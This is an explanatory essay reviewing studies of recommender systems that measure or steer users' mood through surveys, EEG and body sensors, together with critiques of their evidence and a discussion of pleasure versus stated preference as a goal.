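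The Chinese video company Kuaishou asks some viewers, "Are you satisfied with this video?" *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that the question appears on about 0.5 percent of views and that viewers respond less than 2 percent of the time. That is at most about one answer per 10,000 views. The team gave these answers their own small set of adjustable numbers in the ranking model so that the far more plentiful clicks and watch times wouldn't outweigh them. Satisfaction measures rose in live experiments, and Kuaishou now uses the method.

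Meta (2026) also uses sparse survey answers to predict how the rest of its users would respond, by feeding its existing predictions of their behaviour into the survey model. In the Facebook Reels survey, viewers rate how well a video matches their interests on a five-point scale, according to PPC Land's *Meta shifts Facebook Reels beyond engagement metrics with new user survey model* (2026).

Replacing the survey answer with a valence reading would be technically simple, but the readings might come from a less representative group. Meta shows its survey to randomly selected users, whereas people choose whether to buy a headband. If the buyers were mostly young men who like loud music, the model could predict that loud music would also please people unlike them, such as older women.

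### Preferences read from the brain

In the best-known test of collaborative filtering with brain data, *Collaborative Filtering with Preferences Inferred from Brain Signals*, Davis, Spapé and Ruotsalo (2021) recorded the EEG of 31 people as they looked at 240 computer-generated faces. Each face appeared twice in each of three rounds, for half a second at a time. In every round people also marked the faces they found attractive, so each person gave each face a rating from 0 to 3.

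For each person, the team trained two classifiers to predict these ratings from the brain's response to the face. They measured the typical size of the errors with the root mean square error, which is the square root of the average squared error. It was 0.35 for the better classifier and 0.41 for the other, a neural network, compared with 0.53 for random guesses.

The team then put the predicted ratings into a table of people and faces, removed some entries, and used collaborative filtering to estimate people's real ratings for the missing ones. A neural version of the method, starting from the weaker classifier's predictions, brought the error down to 0.29. With the better classifier, two older filtering methods gave errors of 0.34 and 0.35, so filtering barely helped. The three combinations of classifier and filtering method didn't differ significantly when the team varied the share of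 missing entries.

Random guessing is an easy baseline to beat. If random guesses have the same average and spread as the real ratings, always predicting the average rating gives an error smaller by a factor of √2, which here would be about 0.37. By this rough calculation, the better classifier was only slightly more accurate than always predicting the average, which uses no brain data, although neural filtering beat it by more. Filtering also helped four participants whose signals were hard to read. The neural classifier failed to beat chance for them, but their predictions became better than chance once the system used other people's data.

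The classifiers also needed each person's own ratings for training, so people still had to be asked even with the headset. The target was attraction, and although seeing an attractive face may be pleasant, the experiment didn't measure whether anyone felt better.

*Contradicted by the Brain* (Davis, Spapé and Ruotsalo, 2022), a follow-up analysis of the 31 participants, examined faces that a participant had not marked as attractive but most others had. For about half of the participants, software could identify from the brain response which faces the group liked. The researchers suggest that EEG can reveal preferences people don't report. But a participant may instead be noticing that a face is conventionally good-looking without being attracted to it. If so, a recommender that treated the signal as a hidden preference would push everyone towards the popular choice.

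*Predicting Preferences for Unknown Products* (Misawa and Murotani, 2026) used collaborative filtering to predict brain activity. Twenty students looked at pictures of products, mainly food and drinks, while a light-based sensor recorded brain activity behind the forehead. When a product was treated as unseen by a student, the system estimated the student's brain response from other students' recordings, then used that estimate to predict the student's rating.

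| Method | Share of ratings predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Random guesses | 26% |
| Collaborative filtering on ratings alone | 33% |
| Estimated brain activity | about 37% |
| Measured brain activity | about 40% |

Estimating the brain activity instead of measuring it therefore reduced accuracy only slightly. But the random guesses in the first row followed each student's spread of ratings, and always guessing a student's most common rating would be at least as accurate, and usually more so. For one student, predictions from measured brain activity were exactly 35 percent accurate under all 24 combinations of settings, as would happen if the software gave the same answer for every product. Some of the advantage over ratings alone could therefore come from guessing common answers, and the software was again predicting ratings rather than feelings.

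### Short videos and the timing of the signal

EEG-SVRec includes valence ratings. Zhang and colleagues gave 30 students new accounts on a short-video platform and recorded their EEG during 3,657 video viewings. The students could swipe away or press "like" as usual. After each session, they rated every video from 1 to 5 on six scales, including valence, arousal, immersion and interest.

Most cells in a realistic table are empty. The dataset's 30 people and 2,636 videos make 79,080 cells, and its 3,657 viewings fill fewer than 5 percent of them. The average video had 1.4 viewings, which leaves little data for collaborative filtering. By contrast, about 90 percent of the cells in the face experiment were full.

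The team tested five recommendation models with and without EEG features and scored them by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Model | AUC for valence without EEG | With EEG |
|---|---|---|
| FM | 0.635 | 0.649 |
| DeepFM | 0.638 | 0.659 |
| AFM | 0.641 | 0.658 |
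| WideDeep | 0.665 | 0.666 |
| DCN-V2 | 0.586 | 0.625 |

Adding EEG improved all five models, three of them significantly (DeepFM, AFM and DCN-V2). The best model barely improved, and without EEG it still beat the other four with EEG. On this evidence, choosing a better algorithm helps at least as much as adding a 62-channel EEG recording.

The EEG came from the same viewing whose rating the model was predicting, so a recommender couldn't use it to decide whether to show that video. It could use the EEG afterwards to estimate the viewer's rating without asking for it, then use that estimate to choose later videos. The experiment doesn't show how much those later choices would improve.

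Zhang and colleagues also compared ordinary behaviour with the students' ratings. Pressing "like" correlated with valence at 0.51, with immersion at 0.53 and with interest at 0.56. Likes are a fair proxy for pleasantness, though a slightly better one for interest. A correlation of 0.51 means that likes account for about a quarter of the variation in valence, so people liked many videos that didn't make them feel especially good and enjoyed many others without pressing the button.

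### A film recommender driven by the brain

*Investigation of fNIRS Brain Sensing as Input to Information Filtering Systems* (Peck, Afergan and Jacob, 2013) describes a complete recommender that picked films from people's brain signals as they used it. Fourteen volunteers chose their three favourite and three least favourite films from a list, then looked at web pages about them while fNIRS sensors recorded brain activity behind the forehead. The software used these recordings to learn the difference between high and low preference.

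In the test, each person saw 20 film pages for 25 seconds each. The sensors supplied 16 channels of data, and a separate classifier for each channel classified the person's preference as high or low. If at least 80 percent of the classifiers gave a high result, for example, the film got five stars. An ordinary collaborative filter treated these stars as the person's own ratings, compared them with a large database of film ratings, and selected the next page. The system could therefore combine one person's brain data with thousands of people's ratings, although nobody in the database had worn a sensor.

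The volunteers also rated each film, but the recommender did not use those ratings. For films 14 to 20, they gave the brain-based choices an average of 3.6 stars, compared with 2.9 in the control condition. Over all 20 films, the difference was not significant (p = 0.07). A late improvement makes sense because a recommender needs time to learn, but the team seems to have chosen film 14 as the cut-off after seeing the data.

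The control was also weak. Everyone saw the same fixed list of films with average ratings, so almost any recommender that favoured well-liked films might have beaten it. Peck and colleagues point out that 45 percent of the recommendations went to only one participant, so the system wasn't just suggesting the same hits to everyone. But random star ratings would also have led to different recommendations for different people. Feeding such ratings into the same recommender would have been a better control.

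There is some evidence that the brain signals helped. Ratings rose by roughly one star over the session in the brain-signal condition and stayed flat in the control condition. When the software predicted a high preference, people were five times as likely to give the film four or five stars as one or two. Its predictions of low preference were useless, since people were as likely to love those films as to dislike them. People rated the films from their web pages without watching them, so the system predicted only how much they liked the look of a film.

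### Matching a mood

Zhang's experiment includes valence among the things it predicts, but the other brain-based systems so far predict ratings or attraction. Music recommenders more often use mood directly, and many try to match the listener's mood.

Zeng (2025), in *Enhancing Music Recommendation with User Mood Input*, gives a clear example. The listener picks a mood, which the system converts into a valence *v* and an energy level *e*, both from 0 to 1. Every song has its own valence *V* and energy *E*, which software estimates from the audio. The simplest version recommends the songs with the smallest squared distance from the listener:

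distance² = (V − v)² + (E − e)²

Suppose a listener feels low, at *v* = 0.2 and *e* = 0.3. Among the songs that Zeng lists, Mitski's "Last Words of a Shooting Star" (0.10, 0.17) is at a squared distance of 0.03 from that mood and Jason Mraz's "I'm Yours" (0.71, 0.44) is at 0.28, so the system ranks the Mitski song higher. The version Zeng tested adds some randomness so the same mood doesn't always produce the same songs.

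Six participants gave the mood-based songs an average of 3.59 out of 5, compared with 2.67 for songs chosen by similarity to their favourites alone. The difference was statistically significant, but the test treated the 27 ratings per condition as independent when they came from only six people. People who chose "sad" rated the mood-based songs 4.00 and the others 2.00. That suggests they were glad to hear sad music, though the ratings don't show how the music affected their mood.

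It is also unclear whether the participants were matching the mood they had or the one they wanted. Zeng calls the input a "desired mood" in one place and a self-reported mood in another. Someone who feels tense and wants to relax would get opposite playlists under the two readings.

*Words to Waves* (2025) describes a system that estimates the valence and arousal of a sentence the listener types, then recommends songs with similar estimates. It rated the test sentence "I feel numb, like everything has lost meaning" low on both scales and looked for songs that were also low on both. A friend might choose similar songs, but would probably also ask if the person was all right.

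EE-Motion, the headband prototype, ranks the catalogue using a vector for the listener, the listener's live valence and arousal scores, and a valence and arousal profile for each track. A new listener picks up to ten favourite tracks, and the software averages those tracks' vectors to create the listener's vector. This avoids retraining the model for each new listener.

Roccotelli and colleagues measured ranking quality with nDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant tracks appear near the top of a list of ten. With one underlying model, the live version scored 0.0231 and the ordinary offline version 0.0236. With another, the live version scored 0.0164 and the offline version 0.0148. Neither difference was significant. The live version kept the original ranking quality but showed no sign of choosing better music, and the team did not test whether listeners felt better afterwards.

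### Improving a mood

A system designed to improve someone's mood has to predict how they will feel after a song, given how they feel now. Choosing songs with a high valence label isn't enough, because "I'm Yours" may sound cheerful and still irritate someone who has just been through a break-up.

Averages of measured valence can mislead too, because people choose different music in different moods. For example, listeners might average 0.70 before a party song and 0.72 afterwards, but 0.20 before a quiet song and 0.40 afterwards. A table of average valence ranks the party song first, even though the quiet song was followed by an improvement ten times as large. The cells should therefore record the change in valence, or the system should include the starting mood as a feature when it makes predictions. Both require a reading from before the song, and the second requires much more data, because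 the same song may affect sad and happy listeners differently.

Even a change in the valence score can mislead, because people whose mood is unusually low tend to return towards their normal level whatever they hear. A quiet song may therefore get credit for a recovery that would have happened anyway. To separate the song's effect from this natural recovery, a system could sometimes pick songs at random and compare what happens to listeners who started in a similar mood.

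Some projects use a simpler method to try to change a listener's state. *Democratizing Music Therapy* (2026) describes a system that measures the listener's heart rate and searches 26 tracks for a suitable tempo. It picks music at or slightly below the resting heart rate for relaxation and faster music for exercise. The designers decided in advance which tempo should help, so the system doesn't have to predict how a particular listener will respond. Its target is also closer to arousal than to valence. *The BEATS Dataset* (2026), which pairs wearable signals with everyday listening, includes playlists for improving mood and reducing stress. Such data could help researchers test whether these playlists work.

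| System | Signal from the person | What the ranking or prediction aims at |
|---|---|---|
| Davis and colleagues | EEG | Attraction to a face |
| Misawa and Murotani | Light-based brain sensor | Product rating |
| Zhang and colleagues | EEG and viewing history | Likes and six ratings, including valence |
| Peck and colleagues | fNIRS | Film rating |
| Zeng | Mood chosen from a list | Matching the chosen mood |
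| *Words to Waves* | Typed sentence | Matching the expressed mood |
| EE-Motion | EEG and favourite tracks | Fitting taste and current state |
| *Democratizing Music Therapy* | Heart rate | Relaxation or exercise, through tempo |

None of these systems ranks items by how much they are likely to raise measured valence. Commercial music services appear to be even further from doing so. *MeloTune* (2026), which describes a music player that uses phone signals instead of body sensors, reports finding no deployed service that chooses songs by predicting how a listener's mood will develop.

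Changing a system from matching a listener's mood to improving it could require only a small software change. EE-Motion's ranking module accepts any pair of valence and arousal values, and visitors without a headband can set them by dragging a cursor. A designer could enter the mood a listener should reach instead of their current mood, and the module would rank songs for that mood with no other change. It would still be matching songs to a point on the circle. Measuring whether the listener was getting closer to that point would require readings from before and after each song.

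## Systems that measure and steer mood in a loop

A system that measures a listener's valence before and after every song can learn from the effects of its recommendations. Researchers usually describe such a loop as a Markov decision process. At each step the person is in some state, the system makes a recommendation, the person moves to a new state, and the system receives a reward. The state is all the data the system has about the person that might matter, such as measured valence, the hour and the last few songs. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and the recommendation. This assumption often fails for moods, since a bad night's sleep can affect someone all day without appearing in the data.

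The system looks for the policy that collects the most total reward, so it may choose an action that earns a low reward now but leads to higher ones later. For example, it may play a sad song first because the listener will respond better to a cheerful one afterwards.

### Three possible rewards

The simplest reward is the measured valence after each song, which a system maximises by keeping the person in the best possible mood for as much of the time as possible. Another option is the change in valence from before the song to after it, which rewards the system for improving the person's mood. A recovery bonus gives the system a fixed reward, say 1, whenever valence goes from negative to zero or above. This rewards getting people out of bad moods but not improving good moods or preventing bad ones, a gap that a learning system can exploit.

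Suppose Mara starts the evening with a valence of −0.4, and the system can choose between two playlists of three songs.

| Playlist | Valence after each song | Total level | Total change | Recovery bonuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful throughout | 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Sad, then hopeful | −0.5, −0.1, 0.6 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1 |

The cheerful playlist earns more if the reward is the level of Mara's measured mood, while the other playlist earns more if the reward is the change in it. The changes add up to the last reading minus the first, so the readings in between don't affect the total. A system rewarded for change therefore loses no reward by making Mara miserable for two songs, as long as she ends the evening happy. Both playlists earn the same recovery bonus.

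The difference between level and change depends on the evening having an end. Designers of systems that run indefinitely usually discount later rewards, multiplying them by a factor γ, slightly below 1, for every step of delay. Each valence reading then counts once as a gain and again, one step later and slightly discounted, as a loss. The result is

total change = (1 − γ) × total level − starting valence

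The system can't alter the starting valence, so the policy with the highest total level also has the highest total change. The two rewards also lead to the same choice if the system plans only one song ahead, because Mara's current valence is the same whichever song comes next.

Most of the systems that researchers have tried on people use none of these rewards. Instead, someone sets a goal, such as calmness, and the system tries to bring the listener closer to it. The system can stop when the listener reaches the goal, whereas under the level reward more valence is always better.

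### The affective music player

An early example is the Affective DJ, a 1998 prototype by Healey, Picard and Dabek. It stored how much each song changed a listener's skin conductance and used those measurements to choose relaxing or arousing songs. It did poorly in its user test, perhaps because it repeated a few songs too often. *The Affective Remixer*, by Chung and Vercoe, describes a system that estimated the listener's state and rearranged segments of music to change that state.

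Janssen, van den Broek and Westerink (2011), in *Tune in to your emotions*, built a more careful version, the affective music player, which learns how each song affects one listener's body. They measured skin temperature with a small sensor on the little finger. Skin temperature changes slowly, so it suits moods better than brief emotions, and movement disturbs it less than skin conductance or heart rate readings.

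The player averages the signal over the last minute of a song and subtracts the average from the last minute of the song before. It then corrects for the starting level, because a signal that is already high tends to fall whatever comes next. In a later study with skin conductance, for example, one listener's expected change was

0.067 − 0.376 × the level before the song

with levels in standard deviations from that listener's average. If the level was 1 before a song, the expected change was −0.31. A song after which it fell by only 0.10 would therefore get a score of +0.21. This correction deals with much of the problem of natural recovery.

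Each time the listener hears the song, the player records another score for it. It draws a small bell curve around every score and averages the curves, a method called kernel density estimation. The share of the area under the averaged curve that lies above a score of zero is the estimated probability that the song will raise the signal. To reach a bodily goal, the player picks songs that are likely to move the signal in the right direction.

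The player never estimates the listener's feelings while it runs. Janssen and colleagues designed it this way because software was poor at recognising feelings from body signals. They still had to know whether rising or falling skin temperature went with a better mood, so they randomly assigned 24 people to hear eight minutes of either the participants' own choice of uplifting songs or a sad cello piece. The people who heard the uplifting songs had cooler fingers, by a little over one standard deviation, so the team took falling skin temperature as a sign of improving mood. The uplifting songs were probably also livelier than the cello piece, so arousal may explain some of the difference.

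van der Zwaag (2012), in *Music directs your mood*, a doctoral thesis carried out at Philips Research, where Janssen also worked, says the opposite. It associates warmer skin with more pleasant moods and cites the music player's own trial as evidence. It is unclear which is right. A player with the direction reversed could learn a listener's responses perfectly and then reliably choose the songs that made that person feel worse.

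The trial ran for several weeks during people's normal work. According to van der Zwaag's thesis, three people took part, with 27 songs each. Their skin temperatures under the "up" and "down" playlists began to differ from the fourth song, and the thesis also reports a difference in valence. Janssen and colleagues concluded that their models could work despite everyday noise and large differences between listeners. A trial with three people can show that such a player runs in an office, but it is too small to estimate how many listeners the player would work for.

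### Half an hour at the office

Van der Zwaag tested the player on more people, this time using skin conductance to steer the energy part of mood, which is roughly the same as arousal. Ten Philips employees wore finger electrodes at their desks and listened to 36 songs from their own collections in each of nine sessions. Eight of them continued to the second phase. For each person, the player selected the eight songs most likely to raise skin conductance and the eight most likely to lower it.

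Even these songs were unreliable. On average, an "up" song had an estimated 42 percent chance of clearly raising conductance and a 15 percent chance of clearly lowering it. A "down" song had an estimated 47 percent chance of clearly lowering it and a 15 percent chance of clearly raising it. In the remaining cases, conductance would change little.

Each person then completed 18 sessions over about four weeks. Each session began with 16 minutes of neutral songs and continued with up to 32 minutes of up songs, down songs or a mixture that the player chose based on live readings. Conductance rose in every condition, probably because it tends to climb as people work. It rose more with the up songs, and this difference lasted until the end, except briefly at the second song. The "calming" playlists slowed the rise but did not bring conductance below its starting level.

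People filled in a mood questionnaire before and after the 32 minutes. They reported more energy and higher valence after the up songs than after the down songs, but the average shifts were less than about a third of a point on a seven-point scale. The thesis says that both conductance and mood stayed in the chosen state for at least 30 minutes. *Directing Physiology and Mood through Music* (van der Zwaag, Janssen and Westerink, 2013), the journal version, claims this only for conductance. That claim is safer because nobody was asked about their mood during the half hour.

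The player was steering energy, and valence shifted along with it. This may be partly because the up songs were more pleasant. Before the experiment, people had rated them 4.75 out of 7 for pleasantness on average, compared with 4.02 for the down songs, a difference just short of significance. By the eighth song, conductance correlated with reported energy (0.36) but not significantly with valence. Van der Zwaag expects pleasant but low-energy moods to be hard to produce with music in ordinary circumstances, because valence and energy tend to rise and fall together. This would make such a player much less useful to people who want to relax after work.

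Only the sessions with the live mixture were strictly a closed loop. In the others, the player had learned from earlier readings but then played a fixed list of songs. In the live sessions, the player aimed to keep conductance at its average from the first 16 minutes, playing a down song if the latest reading was above that average and an up song otherwise. It missed this target: after the first song, which was always an up song, it chose down songs 79 percent of the time, but conductance still rose about as much as in the up sessions. The thesis suggests that switching between very different songs may have been stressful. The fixed playlists worked better than the live one.

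### When the listener steers the music

*A closed-loop, music-based brain-computer interface for emotion mediation* (Ehrlich, Agres and colleagues, 2019) describes software that composes music continuously instead of choosing songs from a library. The software converts a valence value and an arousal value into musical features. Higher arousal makes the music faster, denser and potentially louder, while higher valence raises the pitch and selects brighter-sounding chords. Eleven people listened to samples and rated how they felt. The median correlation between a person's ratings and the software's settings was 0.74 for arousal and 0.52 for valence.

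The team then connected the software to a 14-electrode EEG headset worn by five men. The system first played each man happy and sad excerpts for three minutes to learn how his brain activity differed between them. After that, it computed a score between 0 (sad) and 1 (happy) twice a second and used that score for both valence and arousal, so the music could move only along a line from slow and sad to fast and happy.

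The men tried to push the music towards happy or sad for 30 seconds at a time, using any method they liked. They mostly recalled emotional memories or imagined future events. Three of the five succeeded in at least one direction by a lenient standard (p < 0.1), and one succeeded in both. Here the listener steered the music, which is the reverse of what a mood-steering recommender does. The men may have changed their own moods, but the experiment tested only whether they could change the score.

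Ehrlich and colleagues had no control group and instead compared each 30-second attempt with the 15 seconds of silent rest before it. Men with a low resting score had to raise it and men with a high one had to lower it, so some of the apparent success may be natural drift back towards the average. The start of the music could also have changed the EEG. The team argued from a statistical analysis of timing that brain activity and music influenced each other, but could not rule out that tensed muscles contributed.

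*A Minimalist Brain–Computer Musical Interface for Real-Time Emotion-Driven Sonification* (Monroy-D'Croz, Ramirez-Melendez and Cespedes-Guevara, 2026) adapted the composing software to work with electrodes at just two forehead sites, the same ones that EE-Motion uses. Twenty-two people each tried 16 times, for 30 seconds at a time, to feel happy or sad while the music followed their EEG. The system's emotion estimate did not differ significantly between the two tasks, and the instruction explained only 0.40 percent of its variation. Nobody asked participants to rate their feelings during the attempts, so they may have felt happy and sad as instructed without the system detecting it.

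Monroy-D'Croz and colleagues recommend a yoked control for future experiments. Some participants would hear music generated from another person's EEG, so it would sound just as varied but would not respond to them. If their mood improved as much as that of people in the real loop, the improvement would be due to the music rather than the feedback. None of the loop experiments described here included this control.

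### Generating music to reach a goal

Generative AI can create a new piece of music for each turn of the loop. *Wearable Music2Emotion* (2025) reports that AI-generated clips produced the intended emotions in 20 people wearing a headband with EEG and light-based sensors, though the clips did not adapt to the listener.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MindMelody*, from a different group than the EEG-SVRec dataset, describe a full loop. Software estimates the listener's valence and arousal from EEG. A language model looks up relevant advice in a collection of about 1,000 entries on music therapy and the psychology of music, then writes a plan that covers tempo, texture and loudness. A music generator turns the plan into a ten-second clip. The system then reads the EEG again and sets the next target:

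next target = current state + α × (goal − current state)

The step size α is between 0 and 1. If the listener's valence is −0.2, the goal is 0.6 and α is 0.5, the next clip aims for 0.2. Small steps let the music start near the listener's mood and move away from it gradually. Like a thermostat, the rule corrects the remaining error each time, and it does not learn a policy from rewards.

In a short pilot study, each participant tried four kinds of music without knowing which was which.

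| Music | Rise in EEG-estimated valence | Rated helpfulness (out of 5) | Rated naturalness (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playlist chosen by a person | 0.18 | 4.01 | 4.34 |
| Generated from text alone | 0.10 | 3.68 | 3.89 |
| Generated from text and a single mood reading | 0.14 | 3.82 | 3.96 |
| Full MindMelody system | 0.22 | 4.18 | 4.12 |

The full system scored slightly higher than the human-chosen playlist on valence and helpfulness. But the paper does not give the number of participants, so it is hard to tell how much the small differences mean. The valence figures also come from EEG, the same kind of signal that guides the music, rather than from people's own reports of how pleasant they felt. The helpfulness ratings are better evidence because they came from the participants. Zhang and colleagues describe the results as a non-clinical pilot, not as proof that the system works as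 therapy.

### A simulated month on social media

*Causally-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Emotion-Aware Social Media Recommendation* (Jain, Pitsko and colleagues, 2025) presents ESMR, the system closest to the decision process described at the start. ESMR recommends short videos to 1,000 simulated users over 30 simulated days. Normally it shows the video a user is most likely to watch. After three or more consecutive days of negative or neutral mood, a learning agent takes over to help the user recover.

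The agent's reward has three parts:

reward = engagement + α × recovery bonus + β × improvement in features linked to mood

α and β are weights, and engagement includes watch time and scrolling. The recovery bonus is 1 when a user moves from a negative mood to a neutral or positive one, and 0 otherwise. For the last part, the team used a statistical method to find features of users' behaviour that seemed to cause the next day's mood. The agent earns reward when those features improve.

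The agent learns by Q-learning, which keeps an estimate of the total future reward from showing a given video to a user in a given state. After each recommendation, it updates the estimate:

new estimate = old estimate + 0.1 × (reward + 0.95 × best estimate for the next state − old estimate)

If the discount γ is 0.95, the old estimate was 2, the reward is 1.5 and the best estimate for the next state is 3, the new estimate is 2.235. Because the formula includes the next state, a video can earn credit for making a later recovery more likely, even if it brings little immediate reward.

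Users averaged 5.22 days in a negative mood with the ordinary engagement model and 2.14 with ESMR. The share of users who repeatedly swung between strongly positive and strongly negative moods fell from 57.5 percent to 0.4 percent, while average engagement reward dropped by only 2.25 percent.

All the users were simulated, however. The team grouped their days by patterns of engagement and gave each group a mood label. High interaction with consistent viewing was labelled "happy", a burst of likes and shares "excited", passive use "disappointed", and heavy scrolling with little watching "stressed". A user could therefore "recover" just by using the app more. The mood-prediction model reproduced these labels with 98.3 percent accuracy, but that figure doesn't measure how well it predicts feelings.

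Another test in the same paper makes it doubtful that rewarding recovery produced most of the improvement, even within the simulation. When the team removed the emotion part of the reward, the number of negative days rose only from 14.98 to 15.45, and recovery became slightly faster, at 7.74 days instead of 7.82, although the paper's text says it became slower. The paper also doesn't explain why the full system has 14.98 negative days in this test and 2.14 in the main results. Removing the engagement part left the engagement score unchanged at 0.188, which makes sense if the mood labels already reward engagement.

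### How long the effects last in people

The longest period of steering in these experiments was 32 minutes, in the office study, and the clearest effect was on skin conductance. In the EEG experiments by Ehrlich and colleagues and Monroy-D'Croz and colleagues, each attempt lasted 30 seconds. The office study ran for weeks, but its analysis compared mood before and after each separate session. It did not test whether people felt better that evening or whether their usual mood improved over the month. A recommender for daily use would need evidence on both, ideally from a trial that compared live steering with yoked playlists and asked people how they felt several hours later.

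## Whether pleasant feeling is a better aim than stated preference

Even if a sensor could measure felt valence perfectly, designers would still have to decide whether to maximise it. The obvious alternative is to recommend what people say they want. That could mean a quick star rating or a considered preference, which a person forms after thinking the matter over with the relevant facts. The choice between felt valence and considered preference depends partly on how well people know what will please them and partly on whether pleasure is all that matters.

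### Two meanings of utility

In modern economics, the utility of an outcome is the weight it carries in someone's choices. Jeremy Bentham used the word in 1789 to mean pleasure and pain. *Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) calls the first decision utility and the second experienced utility, and argues that researchers can measure both and that the two can differ.

Their example is a man with severe amnesia who owns two toasters. One gives him an electric shock whenever he takes out the toast. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock, so he is indifferent between the toasters. His decision utility for them is equal, although his experienced utility is very different. A recommender that learned from his choices would rank the toasters equally, while one that measured his valence would soon steer him to the safe one.

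People with normal memories make a milder version of this mistake. Kahneman and colleagues call the pleasantness of a single moment instant utility, which is treated here as the same thing as felt valence. Total utility is the sum of instant utility over time, and remembered utility is how good or bad people later judge the whole episode to have been. In one experiment, people watched sixteen short film clips, half of them pleasant (such as a coral reef) and half horrible (such as an amputation), and moved a knob to show how they felt from moment to moment. The average of the most intense moment and the final moments predicted their later ratings well, with correlations of 0.77 for the pleasant clips and 0.69 for the horrible ones. After accounting for that average, length hardly mattered, even though the long versions ran for about 120 seconds and the short ones for about 45.

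Because of this peak-end rule, people can remember a longer ordeal as milder than a shorter one. In a trial, doctors left the instrument in place for about an extra minute in a randomly chosen half of 682 colonoscopy patients. The extra minute was uncomfortable, but for many patients it hurt less than what had come before, and the patients given the extra minute remembered the whole procedure as less unpleasant than the others did. People also generally go by memory when they can choose which of several episodes to repeat.

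A star rating that someone gives after a film also relies on memory. Someone could give a film five stars for a superb last scene after two dull hours, whereas a running total of valence would include the dull hours. But Kahneman and colleagues apply their theory only where "a separate value judgment" has already made pleasure a relevant standard, and they don't say that the running total is all that matters.

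### Predicting one's own feelings

When Mara says which of two unseen films she would prefer, she has to predict how she will react to them. The psychologists Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert, who call such predictions affective forecasting, found with their colleagues that people usually overestimate how strongly and for how long an event will affect them. In a 1998 study, young academics expected a tenure decision to affect their happiness for years, but academics who had been denied tenure a few years earlier were about as happy as those who had received it.

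People's errors in predicting their feelings may be smaller than studies suggest. Linda Levine and colleagues argued in 2012 that many experiments asked people to predict how they would feel about an event, then later asked them how they felt in general. Someone who is bitterly disappointed about a job can still feel good in general, so an accurate prediction could be counted as an error.

Exaggeration also leaves a ranking unchanged if it inflates every item by the same proportion. Suppose Mara would feel 0.6 during *Otter River* and 0.1 during *The Salt House*, but expects 0.9 and 0.15. Both predictions are 50% too high, but she still ranks the films correctly. Forecasting errors weaken the case for stated preference only when people predict the wrong order or a difference that doesn't exist. The tenure study found an error of the second kind, because the academics expected a large gap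 where there was hardly any.

People can better predict how much they will enjoy an experience by asking someone who has already had it. In a 2009 experiment by Gilbert, Killingsworth and colleagues, women predicted how much they would enjoy a speed date with a man after seeing either his profile and photograph or another woman's report of how much she had enjoyed her date with him. The other woman's report cut the error by about half, although most participants thought the profile would be more useful.

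Collaborative filtering on valence does the same thing on a large scale, by predicting Mara's feelings from those of people who have already seen the film. This is probably the best practical argument for measuring feelings. It doesn't follow that valence should be the target, because the service could instead tell Mara that people like her felt better during *Otter River* and let her take that into account when she chooses.

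### When engagement misreads people

Much of the appeal of measuring feelings comes from the failures of engagement as a target for recommender systems. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a platform to a party host who refills a guest's empty bowl of potato chips, when the guest may have been hoping the host would take it away. Even a platform whose only aim is to please its users can make this mistake, so bad incentives are not the whole problem.

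Their model divides each user into an impulsive self and a reflective self. After each post, there is a probability *p* that the impulsive self moves straight on to the next one. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. The reflective self gets an average value *v* from each post for as long as it remains interested, and after each post there is a probability *q* that it does. Every post also uses up time that the user could have spent on something else. If that time is worth 1 per post, the averages for a session are

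posts viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − 1)/(1 − q) − p/(1 − p)

The term 1/(1 − q) is the number of posts the reflective self wants. The term p/(1 − p) is the number the user views after that, on impulse, each of which costs 1 and brings the reflective self nothing. Here are some invented numbers, with *v* at 1.5:

| Feed | *q* | *p* | Posts viewed | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
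| Original | 0.90 | 0.50 | 11 | 4.0 |
| Harder to put down | 0.90 | 0.80 | 14 | 1.0 |
| More worthwhile | 0.923 | 0.50 | 14 | 5.5 |

Both changes lengthen the session from 11 posts to 14, so a platform that tracked only session length would count them as equally successful, even though one removes three-quarters of the user's benefit and the other increases it. As the platform raised *p*, engagement would rise steadily until *p* passed about 0.83. The net benefit would then be negative, and the reflective self would suddenly stop opening the app.

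Critics of optimising for clicks often find Kleinberg and colleagues' model useful, but it doesn't favour pleasure over considered preference. It treats the reflective self's preferences as the person's real ones. Chips taste good, so a host who maximised a guest's pleasure from minute to minute might well refill the bowl, even if the guest would, on reflection, prefer no more. The guest could have stated that preference if the host had asked. (People can also crave chips without enjoying them, which is a separate problem.)

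Milli and colleagues, in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), asked Twitter users whether they valued each of about twenty tweets. A tweet scored 1 if the user valued it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not value it. The ten highest-scoring tweets formed a stated-preference timeline, which the team compared with Twitter's own engagement-based one. In a second version, they took half a point off any tweet that was hostile to the other political side. This penalty affected the order only among tweets the user had rated the same, so a hostile tweet that the user valued scored 0.5 and still ranked above a harmless one that left them indifferent.

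The tie-breaking version had the least angry, partisan and hostile content of all the timelines the team compared, including a chronological one, and it satisfied users' stated preferences just as well as the version without the penalty. The team assembled these timelines from ratings it had already collected, and nobody used them as a working feed, so the experiment can't show how they would affect anyone's mood. It does suggest that a platform could remove much of the content that makes engagement-based feeds unpleasant without using a sensor.

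People can also state preferences about values instead of single posts. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) used people's survey answers about their values to weight the tweets in their feeds. It took roughly 270 tweets from each person's recommended feed, picked the top twenty and showed them next to Twitter's own ranking. Answering a survey is much less work for the user than rating every tweet, and a general question about values is less likely to be answered on impulse.

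### The experience machine

The best-known argument against maximising pleasure comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experience they liked. Someone floating in a tank with electrodes attached to their brain would feel exactly as if they were writing a great novel or making a friend. He thought people would have good reason not to plug in for life, because they want to do things and be a certain kind of person, and the experience alone wouldn't give them that.

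A recommender differs greatly from Nozick's tank because it picks real films. But suppose a video could give Mara exactly the same feelings as an evening with her friends. A system that counted only valence would treat the two as equally good, and would probably recommend the video because it is easier to supply.

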